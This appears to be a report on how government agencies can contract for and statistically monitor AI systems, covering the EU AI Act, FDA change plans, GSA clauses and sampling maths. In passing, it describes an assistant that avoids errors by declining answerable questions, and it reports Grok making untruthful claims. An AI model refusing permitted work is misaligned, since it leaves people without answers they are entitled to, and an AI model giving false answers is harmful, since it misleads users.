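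A significant design change ends the exemption and makes the system subject to all the high-risk rules, including a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Replacing the model inside a tool probably counts as significant and rewording its instructions probably doesn't, but many changes in between are open to dispute. The rule also gives vendors a reason to leave an old system unchanged, or to describe a large change as a small one. An agency that wants faults corrected during the exemption should put that duty in the contract and require notice of every change, however the vendor classifies it.

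The Omnibus also softened the requirements for monitoring plans. The Commission had been due to adopt a binding template, but it now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary one. Legislators argue that this lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. But the deadline leaves firms with Annex III systems only three months to use the guidance before the rules start. And because the template is voluntary, an agency comparing two vendors' plans may find that the vendors measure different things.

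### Model clauses for public buyers

In the meantime, EU agencies can ask for monitoring in their contracts. A Commission-supported community of practice for public buyers published model AI clauses in September 2023 and updated them in March 2025 to match the Act. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a full version for high-risk AI, a light version that buyers can adapt for other AI, and a commentary on how to use both.

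The light clauses may prove more useful for everyday purchases. A chatbot that tells people when to file a form is probably not high-risk, so Articles 20, 72 and 73 would not cover it even after 2027. A wrong date could still cost someone a month's income. According to the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, the commentary recommends the light clauses for this kind of case, where a system is not high-risk but its use could still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

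No buyer has to use either the light or the high-risk clauses, so the Oregon guide is misleading when it describes the light clauses as entirely voluntary, "unlike the high-risk clauses". *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, calls the whole set non-binding. The disclaimer in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) describes it as a working document that does not reflect an official position. The Act binds providers of high-risk AI even if a buyer leaves out the clauses, but that buyer loses its own contractual remedy.

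Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model AI clauses for government buyers. Whichever clauses an agency starts from, it still has to set its own threshold for requiring a correction and the number of days the vendor has to make it.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Medical device regulators had to deal with frequently changing software before most purchasing offices did. A firm that significantly changes a device normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That works for an artificial hip joint that is redesigned every few years, but not for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

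In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, a plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, including the data it will use and the score the new version must reach. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

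Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The plan could allow the maker to retrain the program on images from those scanners if the new version still catches at least 90% of strokes in a test set not used for training. If the new version catches 88%, the maker keeps the old one in service. Extending the program to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and generally require a new application.

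Congress also let the FDA require that a plan provide for notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. An agency buying ordinary AI could borrow most of this arrangement. Its contract could list which changes the vendor may make freely, which need a test with an agreed pass mark, and which need the agency's consent.

A change control plan does little to prevent drift, because it covers only the changes the maker makes to the software. If a hospital starts treating older patients, the software may give worse results even though nobody has changed it. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days, but a gradual loss of accuracy may not produce any single event that anyone recognises as reportable.

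The FDA has acknowledged that it needs better ways to measure performance in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how to detect and respond to changes in performance, including which measurements to use, where the data should come from and what should trigger a response. The request for comment imposed no new duty, but it suggests that even a regulator with long experience of product safety had not settled on a standard method that an agency could copy into a contract.

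Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices can build AI monitoring into the plans that EU device law already requires, as long as the protection is equivalent. Under Article 73, they have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already has its own system for reporting injuries.

### A legal duty compared with a negotiated one

An agency can enforce its contract with a vendor itself. If the vendor misses an agreed accuracy target in May, the agency may be able to withhold part of June's payment. It can also decide to do nothing, perhaps because it depends on the vendor or would rather not publicise the failure. An applicant who was refused because of a faulty tool usually has no right to enforce the contract. However, anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a regulator, which doesn't need the agency's permission to act.

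Regulators can be slow, however, and some EU countries do not have one in place. The Future of Privacy Forum found in July 2026 that only five countries had fully notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act, and that three more were awaiting final national decisions. The AI Office supervises some systems built on general-purpose models, mainly where the same company or group makes both the model and the system. When a national authority asks it to act on one of these systems, it has up to four months to say whether it will. An agency with a failing system cannot wait that long, so it needs a contractual right to suspend use or switch to another version.

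An agency can negotiate monitoring for any AI system it buys, whereas the EU's AI Act covers fewer systems but more of the firms behind them. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That estimate predates the spread of chatbots, which now have to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but most AI still falls outside the high-risk rules.

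US integrators have trouble passing government terms up to developers, but Article 25 of the AI Act makes this easier. It requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. An integrator with a high-risk product will therefore have more leverage over a reluctant developer than its contract with the agency could give it.

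Small vendors get some relief from the EU rules. The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which the Act previously offered only to the smallest. For many breaches, the maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower of the two. The Omnibus extends the lower limit to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the medium-sized category but have fewer than 750 employees. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of at most €3 million, while a firm with the same turnover but too many employees to qualify would risk up to €15 million.

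None of this removes the duty to monitor. Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks and does not mention the size of the firm, so a twelve-person company selling an eligibility tool may need much the same checks as a multinational. At six minutes per decision, checking 500 decisions a month takes 50 hours. The labour cost is minor on a contract worth €5 million a year but serious on one worth €50,000.

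A legal duty can still be cheaper for a small vendor with many customers, because the vendor can write one monitoring plan for its product and spread the cost across all of them. If ten agencies each negotiate their own measures, schedules and report formats, the vendor could have to run ten monitoring programmes. Agencies could avoid much of that cost by agreeing on common measures and reports, while keeping their own thresholds and secret test questions.

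## How a contract defines unacceptable behaviour and its consequences

A clause that only tells the vendor to "correct inaccurate answers" is hard to enforce. The vendor can reply that the answer was accurate enough, that a few errors in ten thousand are normal, or that it fixed the problem last week. To rule out these replies, the agency has to write seven things into the term:

- a description of the behaviour, clear enough that two people reading the same answer would usually agree on whether it counts;
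- a measure, which fixes what someone counts and what total they divide it by;
- a threshold, given as a count or a rate;
- a measurement schedule, which fixes who measures and how often;
- a deadline for correction;
- a test that the correction worked;
- a consequence if the vendor misses the deadline or fails the test.

People drafting a contract can easily forget to include a test of whether a correction worked. Without one, the vendor decides when the correction is finished. It might add a filter that blocks the exact question in the complaint but lets every rewording through.

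### Zero limits, rates and comparisons

Some behaviour is unacceptable even once. If a benefits assistant shows one claimant another claimant's bank details, the agency has to act that day, however good the other answers were. A limit of zero on such behaviour lets a single confirmed case trigger the vendor's duties, without implying that the system will be perfect. But a harsh penalty for one case gives the vendor a reason to keep quiet. The vendor will often be the first to see a leak in its own logs, so the contract should treat a vendor that reports one within hours more leniently than a vendor that the agency catches.

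For ordinary mistakes, the contract needs to limit how often they occur, but such limits cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to name. Comparing each new version with the one it replaces covers more, since the test can include every kind of question that the assistant handles. If an update makes the assistant worse at explaining which documents to send, its score falls even though the contract sets no limit on bad advice about documents. The comparison can't catch drift, because drift happens without a change of version.

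### An invented example: the benefits assistant

In an invented example, a federal agency pays $50,000 a month for an assistant that answers 10,000 benefits questions a week. The contract allows wrong eligibility advice in at most 1% of answers and forbids the assistant from disclosing another person's data. No new version may score more than two percentage points below the old one on the held-back test set.

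| Part of the term | Wrong eligibility advice | Another person's data | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | An answer that would mislead someone about whether they qualify, under the rules in force that day | An answer that reveals personal information to someone with no right to it | A version that does worse on the agency's test questions than the version it would replace |
| Measure | Wrong answers as a share of all answers, from a random sample | Number of confirmed cases, from an automatic scan of every answer and from complaints | Percentage correct on the held-back test set, with both versions set up as the public would use them |
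| Threshold | More than 1% | One case | More than two points below the old version |
| Schedule | Vendor every week; agency every quarter | Vendor every day | Agency before every release, including changes to instructions or filters |
| Deadline for correction | Send affected questions to staff within one working day; repair within ten | Cut off access to case records within one hour of discovery; tell the agency within 24 | Keep the old version in service; if the new one is already live, roll back within 24 hours |
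| Test of the correction | At most 1% wrong for two weeks running, and a pass on new questions about the failed topic | The original question and 200 variations reveal nothing | The revised version scores within two points on fresh questions |
| Consequence | 10% off the monthly fee, then 20%, then 30%; termination for cause after a third failed month | Suspension without pay until the agency approves a restart; termination if the same cause produces a second case | No release; no fee for days when a failing version stays in service after the deadline |

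At 10,000 answers a week, a 1% limit allows 100 wrong answers a week, or about 5,200 a year. Before accepting the limit, the agency should find out, if it can, how often its own staff get the same questions wrong.

The effect of a percentage limit depends on which answers are included in the total. Suppose only 2,000 of the 10,000 weekly questions concern eligibility. Then 100 wrong answers about eligibility are 1% of all answers but 5% of the eligibility answers. An overall percentage can also hide serious failures in one part of the service. If 100 people a week ask about a grant for carers and the assistant gives them all wrong answers, it can still meet the limit. The agency could add a looser limit for each benefit, although there will be few answers to check for the smallest benefits.

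A vendor can reduce wrong advice most easily by having the assistant give less advice. An assistant that refers every question to the office makes no mistakes about eligibility. The contract therefore also needs to limit how often the assistant declines to answer questions that the published rules settle.

The two-point rule also has a loophole. A vendor could release five versions in a year, each scoring two points below the last, and take the score from 95 to 85 without breaking the rule. The agency can close the loophole by also comparing every version with the one it accepted at the start.

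These comparisons need both versions to be available at once. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the final GSA clause kept the earlier drafts' 30- and 15-day overlaps between versions, still subject to reasonable efforts. The contractor must also make best efforts to supply tools for testing the system as its government users see it. Zava points out that the overlap is useless to a buyer with no tests ready to run. The agency should also avoid building those tests on a vendor's own testing service, which the vendor can discontinue too. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its Evals dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026.

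### Where each part goes

A US agency would divide these terms between two documents. One is the quality assurance surveillance plan (QASP), which sets out how behaviour is measured, typically with a row for each behaviour. The row for wrong eligibility advice might set a limit of 1% of answers, with a random sample checked weekly by the vendor and quarterly by the benefits policy unit. The plan should mention the held-back test set but not include its questions, because the vendor will probably read the plan.

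The contract itself should state the description, threshold, deadline, test of the correction and consequence, even if the QASP repeats some of them. A QASP is usually the government's own plan for inspecting the work, so a vendor could argue that it never agreed to a deduction that appears only there. But keeping the inspection details in the plan usually lets the agency check more often after a bad month without renegotiating the contract.

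A vendor's standard terms could undo these requirements if they don't promise any accuracy. Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA's clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those that users accept with a click. The override covers only what is in GSA's clause, so an agency that adds its own thresholds should state that they also take priority over the vendor's terms.

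### A contested definition: the Unbiased AI Principles

Published rules settle who qualifies for a benefit, which makes wrong eligibility advice fairly easy to define. Political bias is much harder. In M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to write contract requirements for large language models around two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. It must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
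- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in its output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Both principles come from an executive order of July 2025. The government's stated reason is that the models it buys should be reliable and free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas", and OMB presents its memorandum as a way to increase public trust. There is a reasonable case for this, since people usually can't choose which assistant answers their questions about a public service, and they pay for it through their taxes whatever their politics. The memorandum also does not change the rules that agencies make for AI outside government.

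An agency can turn much of the truth-seeking principle into an enforceable term. It can write questions with known answers and questions that the available evidence can't settle, then measure how often the model answers the first kind correctly and expresses uncertainty about the second. OMB similarly lists scores on straightforward and ambiguous questions among the results that agencies may request. An agency that knows the correct answers can hold a vendor to an error rate without knowing how the model reaches its answers. This is possible even if language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual, as Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*.

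Neutrality is hard to test. OMB mentions one method, testing pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for a higher minimum wage and the best case against it, then compare the length and tone of the two answers. OMB doesn't say how large a difference is acceptable. Equal treatment also isn't always truthful, since the evidence sometimes favours one side. The ban on intentional bias is even harder to test because a tester can't tell from the output what the developer intended.

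The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other civil society groups asked GSA in August 2026 to remove the principles from its draft clause. They called the provision technically infeasible, poorly defined and vulnerable to political misuse, according to EPIC (2026). GSA had not explained how developers should implement or measure terms such as "objectivity", yet it wanted to use the government's own benchmarks to judge compliance. Whoever wrote those benchmarks would therefore decide what the terms meant. The groups feared that an administration could use this power to make developers alter their models to suit its politics, since noncompliance could end a contract and leave the contractor with the costs.

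This objection is much stronger against neutrality than against truthfulness. Secret test questions are fair when people agree on what a right answer looks like, as they mostly do about filing deadlines. People disagree about what a neutral answer on the minimum wage looks like, so a vendor that failed a secret test on it couldn't know whether the test was fair.

A vague standard also makes it easy to excuse a vendor. Hickok's organisation belongs to a group that warned OMB about Grok, xAI's model. She cites Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. In March 2026 she wrote that the administration had taken no action and kept expanding Grok's use, although the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told senators that the repercussions for selling an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Under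 a published threshold, someone would at least have had to explain why Grok passed.

### What GSA changed in October 2026

GSA partly addressed the objection. Pullin and colleagues noted that its June draft required contractors to "ensure" that their models followed the principles and dropped the March draft's qualifier about commercial efforts. The final clause leaves out the list of principles and requires "reasonable efforts" to provide factual and objective answers. Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request, and GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

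Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". Others still had doubts about the wording. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration with a political agenda could still interpret the new duty broadly, though he sees less room for abuse than before.

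A reasonable-efforts standard is fair for ideology, where nobody can define the result, but too weak for eligibility advice, because a careful vendor could meet it while 4% of its assistant's answers were wrong. An agency using GSA's clause for the benefits assistant should keep the 1% limit as a separate term and state that reasonable efforts do not excuse a vendor that exceeds it.

### Notice, payment and ratings

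An agency normally begins by giving the vendor written notice and a cure period, which is time to correct the fault before the agency does anything more severe. The notice should identify the limit the vendor broke, give the evidence and set a deadline. GSA's March draft included neither a cure period nor any duty to explain the government's finding, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under the June draft, contractors owed the costs of removing a system only if they failed to fix the problem after specific written notice, and the government had to disclose enough for them to understand its finding. An agency that wants notice and a cure period should write them into its own contract rather than rely on the final clause to include them.

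A finding from a held-back test set is awkward to explain to the vendor, because any question the agency reveals becomes useless for later tests. A sensible compromise is to give the vendor perhaps ten of the failed questions, replace those, and keep the rest secret.

The length of the cure period matters because the assistant keeps answering people during it. If it starts giving wrong advice in 3% of answers, a 30-day cure period allows nearly 1,300 wrong answers. The invented contract therefore gives the vendor one working day to redirect the affected questions to staff and ten to fix the problem.

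The agency can also withhold or reduce payment. Many US service contracts let an agency require the vendor to redo defective work or, where that is impossible, cut the price to match the lower value. A vendor can't redo last month's wrong advice, so a price cut fits better. A flat deduction of 10% would cost the benefits vendor $5,000 a month. If the repair costs $40,000, the vendor saves money by accepting the deduction for seven months instead of making the repair. Rising deductions, followed by termination, would make delay more expensive than the repair. US courts may refuse to enforce a sum that bears no reasonable relation to the likely loss, so the deductions can't rise without limit.

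Federal agencies also record contractors' performance in a shared database, the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System, which other agencies consult when they award contracts. A firm that wants more federal work can lose far more from a bad rating than from a deduction. But ratings are often issued only once a year, and a bad one goes to the firm that holds the contract even when another firm's model caused the problem.

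An agency may also decline to extend the contract, which is simpler than termination because the agency doesn't have to prove a breach. For supply-chain risks, GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) lists temporary removal of a product while the contractor corrects the problem. If the contractor can't correct it, the listed options are permanent removal, a refusal to extend the contract, and cancellation or termination. Although supply-chain risks are a different problem, much the same steps would suit an AI system that keeps failing its tests.

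### Suspension

Will reports that under the final GSA clause, the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". An agency no longer has to show a performance problem first, which helps when an assistant may be leaking data and nobody yet knows why.

The new wording disadvantages the vendor because it sets no condition for ending a suspension. The agency's own contract should therefore state which test the vendor has to pass and whether the fee continues in the meantime. The wording also weakens the protection contractors gained when GSA softened the duty on bias, because the government could test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", dislike the result and suspend the model without defining the phrase.

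Suspending a busy service is expensive for the agency too. If staff spent six minutes on each question, replacing the benefits assistant would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time employees. An agency that has not planned for this will hesitate to use its right to suspend the service, and the vendor will know this.

### Termination and materiality

Termination for cause ends the contract because the vendor failed to perform. An agency can also terminate for its own convenience, but it then normally pays the vendor for the work done and some of the costs of stopping. If a vendor successfully challenges a termination for cause, under US contracts it generally becomes a termination for convenience, and the agency has to pay. To defend a termination for cause, the agency therefore needs dated measurements, the AI system's answers on which they were based, and proof that it gave notice.

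The agency should secure those records before it closes the contract. Zava reports that the final GSA clause then requires the contractor to permanently delete government data, including backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. These data include what the assistant told each claimant, and the agency may have no other record of the bad advice if it has to reopen claims later.

OMB tries to make termination easier by telling agencies that they should identify relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". A term is material if it matters enough to the bargain for a breach to justify serious consequences. The label is meant to support termination for default, which is the non-commercial equivalent of termination for cause. OMB has in mind a vendor that refuses to correct identified noncompliance, so one biased answer would not be enough to justify termination.

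The provision also covers only the requirements in OMB's two lists of information to request from vendors, such as model cards and the results of bias tests. Neither list includes a limit on wrong answers, so an agency that wants to be able to terminate the contract over wrong eligibility advice should itself label the 1% limit as material.

Labelling a requirement material may also matter in fraud cases. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid can owe triple damages, but only if the lie was material. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a label in the contract does not settle whether it was. The Court also said that if the government pays in full despite knowing of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency therefore weakens its own case if it calls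 its error limit material but pays in full through six months of known failures.

After termination for cause, the contractor may owe the agency decommissioning costs, which would presumably include moving records and removing the system. The March draft did not limit these costs. The final clause caps them at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order, according to Will. If the benefits assistant's order is worth $600,000 for the year, the contractor owes at most $150,000. If decommissioning costs $220,000, the agency pays the other $70,000.

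A cap lets a small vendor know before it bids the most it could lose in this way. However, the agency's cost of leaving depends more on how much of its work it has built around the system than on the value of the order.

### Where leverage fails

Some vendors charge so little that losing even the full payment would not deter them. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok to the federal government for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI had a $1 contract. Twenty-five percent of a $0.42 order is about ten cents. With deals like these, an agency has to rely on suspension and on the vendor's hopes of better-paid work later.

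Deductions don't help much either when a reseller or platform operator can't alter the model. Palantir, which gives its customers access to other firms' models, told GSA that it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how someone else's system works (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The objection to "every aspect" is reasonable, but a platform operator can usually send questions to staff or cut off access to case records without changing the model, and those are the urgent steps in the benefits contract.

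Rollback is harder, because the developer decides when to retire an old version. Zava explains that when a third party retires a model, the final GSA clause requires the contractor only to tell the government within five business days of hearing about it, and to make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. For example, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. If a contractor took all five business days, the agency would have about 54 of the 61 days left, which is long enough to test a successor but probably too short to buy a different product. A better term would let a reseller choose between getting the model fixed, switching to another model that passes the agency's tests, and giving up the contract.

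Threats to suspend or terminate also fail if the agency has no substitute. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that, under the March draft, the government would have to buy from smaller and less capable vendors if the leading providers left. Firms that sell to the government have an interest in making this argument, and some warned GSA that they might look for government work outside its contracts. But the same problem can arise with a single purchase. If only one assistant works with an agency's twenty-year-old case system, its vendor can be fairly sure that the agency won't switch it off.

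An agency can reduce this dependence before it signs. It can keep a second model tested and ready, and it can copy the requirement in GSA's March draft that vendors provide exports complete enough for another system to reconstruct the records. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also make rollback more secure, because the agency or its host can keep the old version after the publisher has replaced it. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, argued in a July 2026 letter that such models help users avoid lock-in to one provider. Nvidia is right about lock-in, though it has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that run these models. That control also brings extra work, since a publisher with no contract has no duty to correct anything, and the agency would have to find the faults and pay someone to fix them.

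## What statistics says monitoring can detect

The benefits assistant's contract allows wrong eligibility advice in at most 1% of answers and requires the vendor to check a random sample every week, but it doesn't specify the sample size. If the sample is too small, it may contain no errors even in a bad week. If 1% of answers are wrong and the vendor checks 100 of them, it will find no errors in 37% of weeks.

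### What a clean sample proves

A vendor that checks n answers and finds no errors can't conclude that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and errors occur independently, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 answers and a true rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. At any higher rate, the chance is smaller. After 300 answers with no errors, the agency can therefore treat 1% as an upper limit on the error rate, though a system with a rate of exactly 1% would pass this check about one time in twenty.

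Statisticians call this ceiling a 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the rule of three: when p is small, the bound is almost exactly 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in their own operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death or complication has shown only that the risk is probably below 5%.

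The rule also applies to the contract's test for a repaired data leak, in which the original question and 200 variations must reveal nothing. A pass shows that fewer than about 1.5% of such variations still reveal the data, but only if the 200 resemble what people actually type.

The contract should state the confidence level, since a lower one needs fewer answers. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records match a description, uses a 90% bound of 2.303 ÷ n when a sample contains no matches. At that confidence level, about 230 answers with no unacceptable behaviour would support the 1% limit. At 99% confidence, the vendor would need about 460.

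A good vendor would often fail a test that requires 300 answers without an error. An assistant that is wrong only 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would pass in just 22% of attempts. The agency could allow one error in a larger sample of 473 and get the same 95% assurance. It could instead require that at most 1% of the sampled answers be wrong, but passing would be weak evidence of compliance, because three errors in 300 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Whoever drafts the contract has to decide whether the vendor must prove that its error rate is under the limit or the agency must prove that it is over.

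An upper bound is also a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% bounds can make later decisions worse, and recommends combining the sample with whatever else is known. If 300 answers without an error had not ruled out 100 wrong answers a week, an agency that hired enough staff to deal with 100 would probably hire too many. The paper's advice is good for planning but less helpful in a contract dispute, because the agency and the vendor would start from different views of how reliable the assistant was.

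### How many answers it takes to notice a rise

Suppose the assistant has been wrong 1% of the time, and the agency wants to know if that rate doubles. The agency has to choose what chance of a false alarm it will accept when nothing has changed, conventionally 5%. It also has to choose the power of the test, which is the chance of raising the alarm when the rate has doubled. A common choice is 80%, which means the test misses one doubling in five.

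NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the formula for a known baseline p₀ and a worse rate p₁:

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 to 80% power. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, the two terms in the numerator are 0.1637 and 0.1178. Their sum divided by 0.01 is 28.15, and squaring this gives 793 answers. The agency would raise the alarm if 13 or more of them were wrong.

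The formula uses a smooth curve to approximate a count of whole numbers. Calculated with exact binomial probabilities, that rule has 80% power, as intended, but a 6% false alarm rate. NIST also gives a correction that increases the sample size by 1 ÷ (p₁ − p₀), or 100 answers here. With 893 answers and an alarm at 15, the false alarm rate falls to about 4% and power stays close to 80%.

At six minutes an answer, checking 793 answers takes 79 hours, so doing it weekly would occupy two full-time employees. Detecting smaller changes requires far more answers. A rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 2,830 answers to detect, and a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes about 16,300, which is more than the assistant produces in a week. With 300 answers, a test that keeps false alarms under 5% would detect a doubling 39% of the time.

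A test that raises no alarm therefore provides little information unless somebody has worked out its power. In NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a factory with a historical defect rate of 10% tries a new process and finds 26 defects in 200 silicon wafers, or 13%. The test statistic is 1.414, below the 1.645 needed to conclude that the defect rate has risen. The new process may well be worse, but a sample of 200 wafers is too small to establish that from this difference.

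These figures assume that the agency knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate the old rate from a sample too, it needs about 1,830 answers from each period to detect the same doubling. The same difficulty affects the rule for new versions, which compares two measured scores. To detect a fall from 95% to 93% with the same error risks, the agency would need about 1,740 separate questions for each version. Putting the same questions to both versions usually reduces the number, because a question that both get right adds no noise to the comparison. But with a test set of 200 questions, a two-point rule would often penalise or clear a vendor by chance.

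### False alarms when faults are rare

Checking by hand is slow, so a vendor will usually want software to scan every answer. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 10 of a week's 10,000 answers are bad, it will flag, on average, about 100 good answers and 9 or 10 bad ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
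| Good answers | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All answers | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

On average, only 9.5 of the 109.4 flags (8.7%) are right. The classifier is rarely wrong about an answer, but there are 999 good answers for every bad one, so the small share of good answers it wrongly flags outnumbers all the bad ones.

Catching more of the bad answers would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all 10, the share would rise only to 9.1%. If its catch rate stayed the same but it wrongly flagged 0.1% of good answers instead of 1%, the share would rise to 49%. *The First Positive* makes the same point about a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. One false positive per 13,000 healthy people is enough to reduce the share of positive results that are correct from 100% to 4.9%.

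A classifier like this is still useful for finding faults. Staff could read the 109 flagged answers in 11 hours and find nine or ten bad ones. They would need about 950 hours to find that many by reading answers at random. But letting the classifier block answers automatically, or deducting a payment for each flag, would be a mistake because more than 90% of the blocks and deductions would be wrong.

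### Estimating the true rate from the flags

Although most individual flags are wrong, their total can reveal the true error rate if the agency knows how often the classifier errs. The flagged rate has two parts, correct flags on bad answers and false flags on good ones:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

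true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the week above, that is (1.094% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%), which gives the true rate of 0.1%. The same formula can convert a contract limit into a limit on flags, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does for language models that grade other models' answers. A true rate of 1% gives a flagged rate of 1% + 94% × 1%, or 1.94%, so the vendor of the benefits assistant should expect about 194 flags a week at the limit, rather than 100.

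The correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate when errors are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags 1.1% of good answers rather than the assumed 1%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%. If it wrongly flags 0.9%, the estimate falls slightly below zero, which is impossible for a true error rate. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points would require checking about 38,000 good answers by hand. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this failure on one catalogue of films, where three of the four corrected rates were negative. It had only three human labels from which to estimate one of the judge's error rates.

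Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to put a margin on the corrected figure. Write r for the flagged rate among n scanned answers, and t for the estimated true rate. Let f be the false-positive rate, measured on G good answers, and s the detection rate, measured on B bad ones. Before some adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin is

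1.96 × √[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/G + t² s(1 − s)/B ] ÷ (s − f)

With 10,000 scanned answers, 1,000 hand-checked good ones and 100 hand-checked bad ones, the margin of error at a true rate of 0.1% is about 0.7 percentage points. The agency would learn only that the rate is between zero and 0.8%. At a true rate of 5%, the margin is about 0.8 points, so the agency could easily show that the vendor has broken a 1% limit. Scanning more answers barely narrows either margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hand-checked answers.

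Collecting the bad answers is also difficult. At an error rate of 0.1%, someone would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100 bad ones. Using only answers the classifier has already flagged would make its detection rate look perfect. Vendors can write bad answers themselves, but these may be easier to spot than real mistakes.

Some classifiers' results cannot be corrected to estimate the true defect rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent whose automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. A gate that never flags such defects reports zero whatever their true rate is.

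Replacing the model can change the classifier's error rates. If a new version of the assistant writes longer answers, the classifier might wrongly flag 1.5% of the acceptable ones. An agency that still assumed the old false-positive rate of 1% would estimate an error rate of 0.63% when the true rate was still 0.1%, and might order an unnecessary rollback. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that reusing a judge's error rates across models can even reverse a comparison between them. He measured the quality of each automatic judge by its detection rate minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying the judge's error rates for one model to both produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The agency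 should have the classifier's error rates measured again whenever the vendor changes the model, preferably before anyone compares the versions.

Agencies can take the wording for all this from standard E2334, published by the industrial standards body ASTM (2009). It covers upper bounds on a defect rate and the sample sizes needed to demonstrate them. It also allows for misclassification if the misclassification rates are reliably established.

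### Watching week after week

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a test run once, but a vendor that runs the test every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵²). After two or three false alarms, staff will start ignoring the alarm.

The crude remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, which requires much stronger evidence each week. With 793 answers a week, the alarm would go off at 19 errors instead of 13, and the chance of noticing a doubling of the error rate in any one week would fall from 80% to about 24%.

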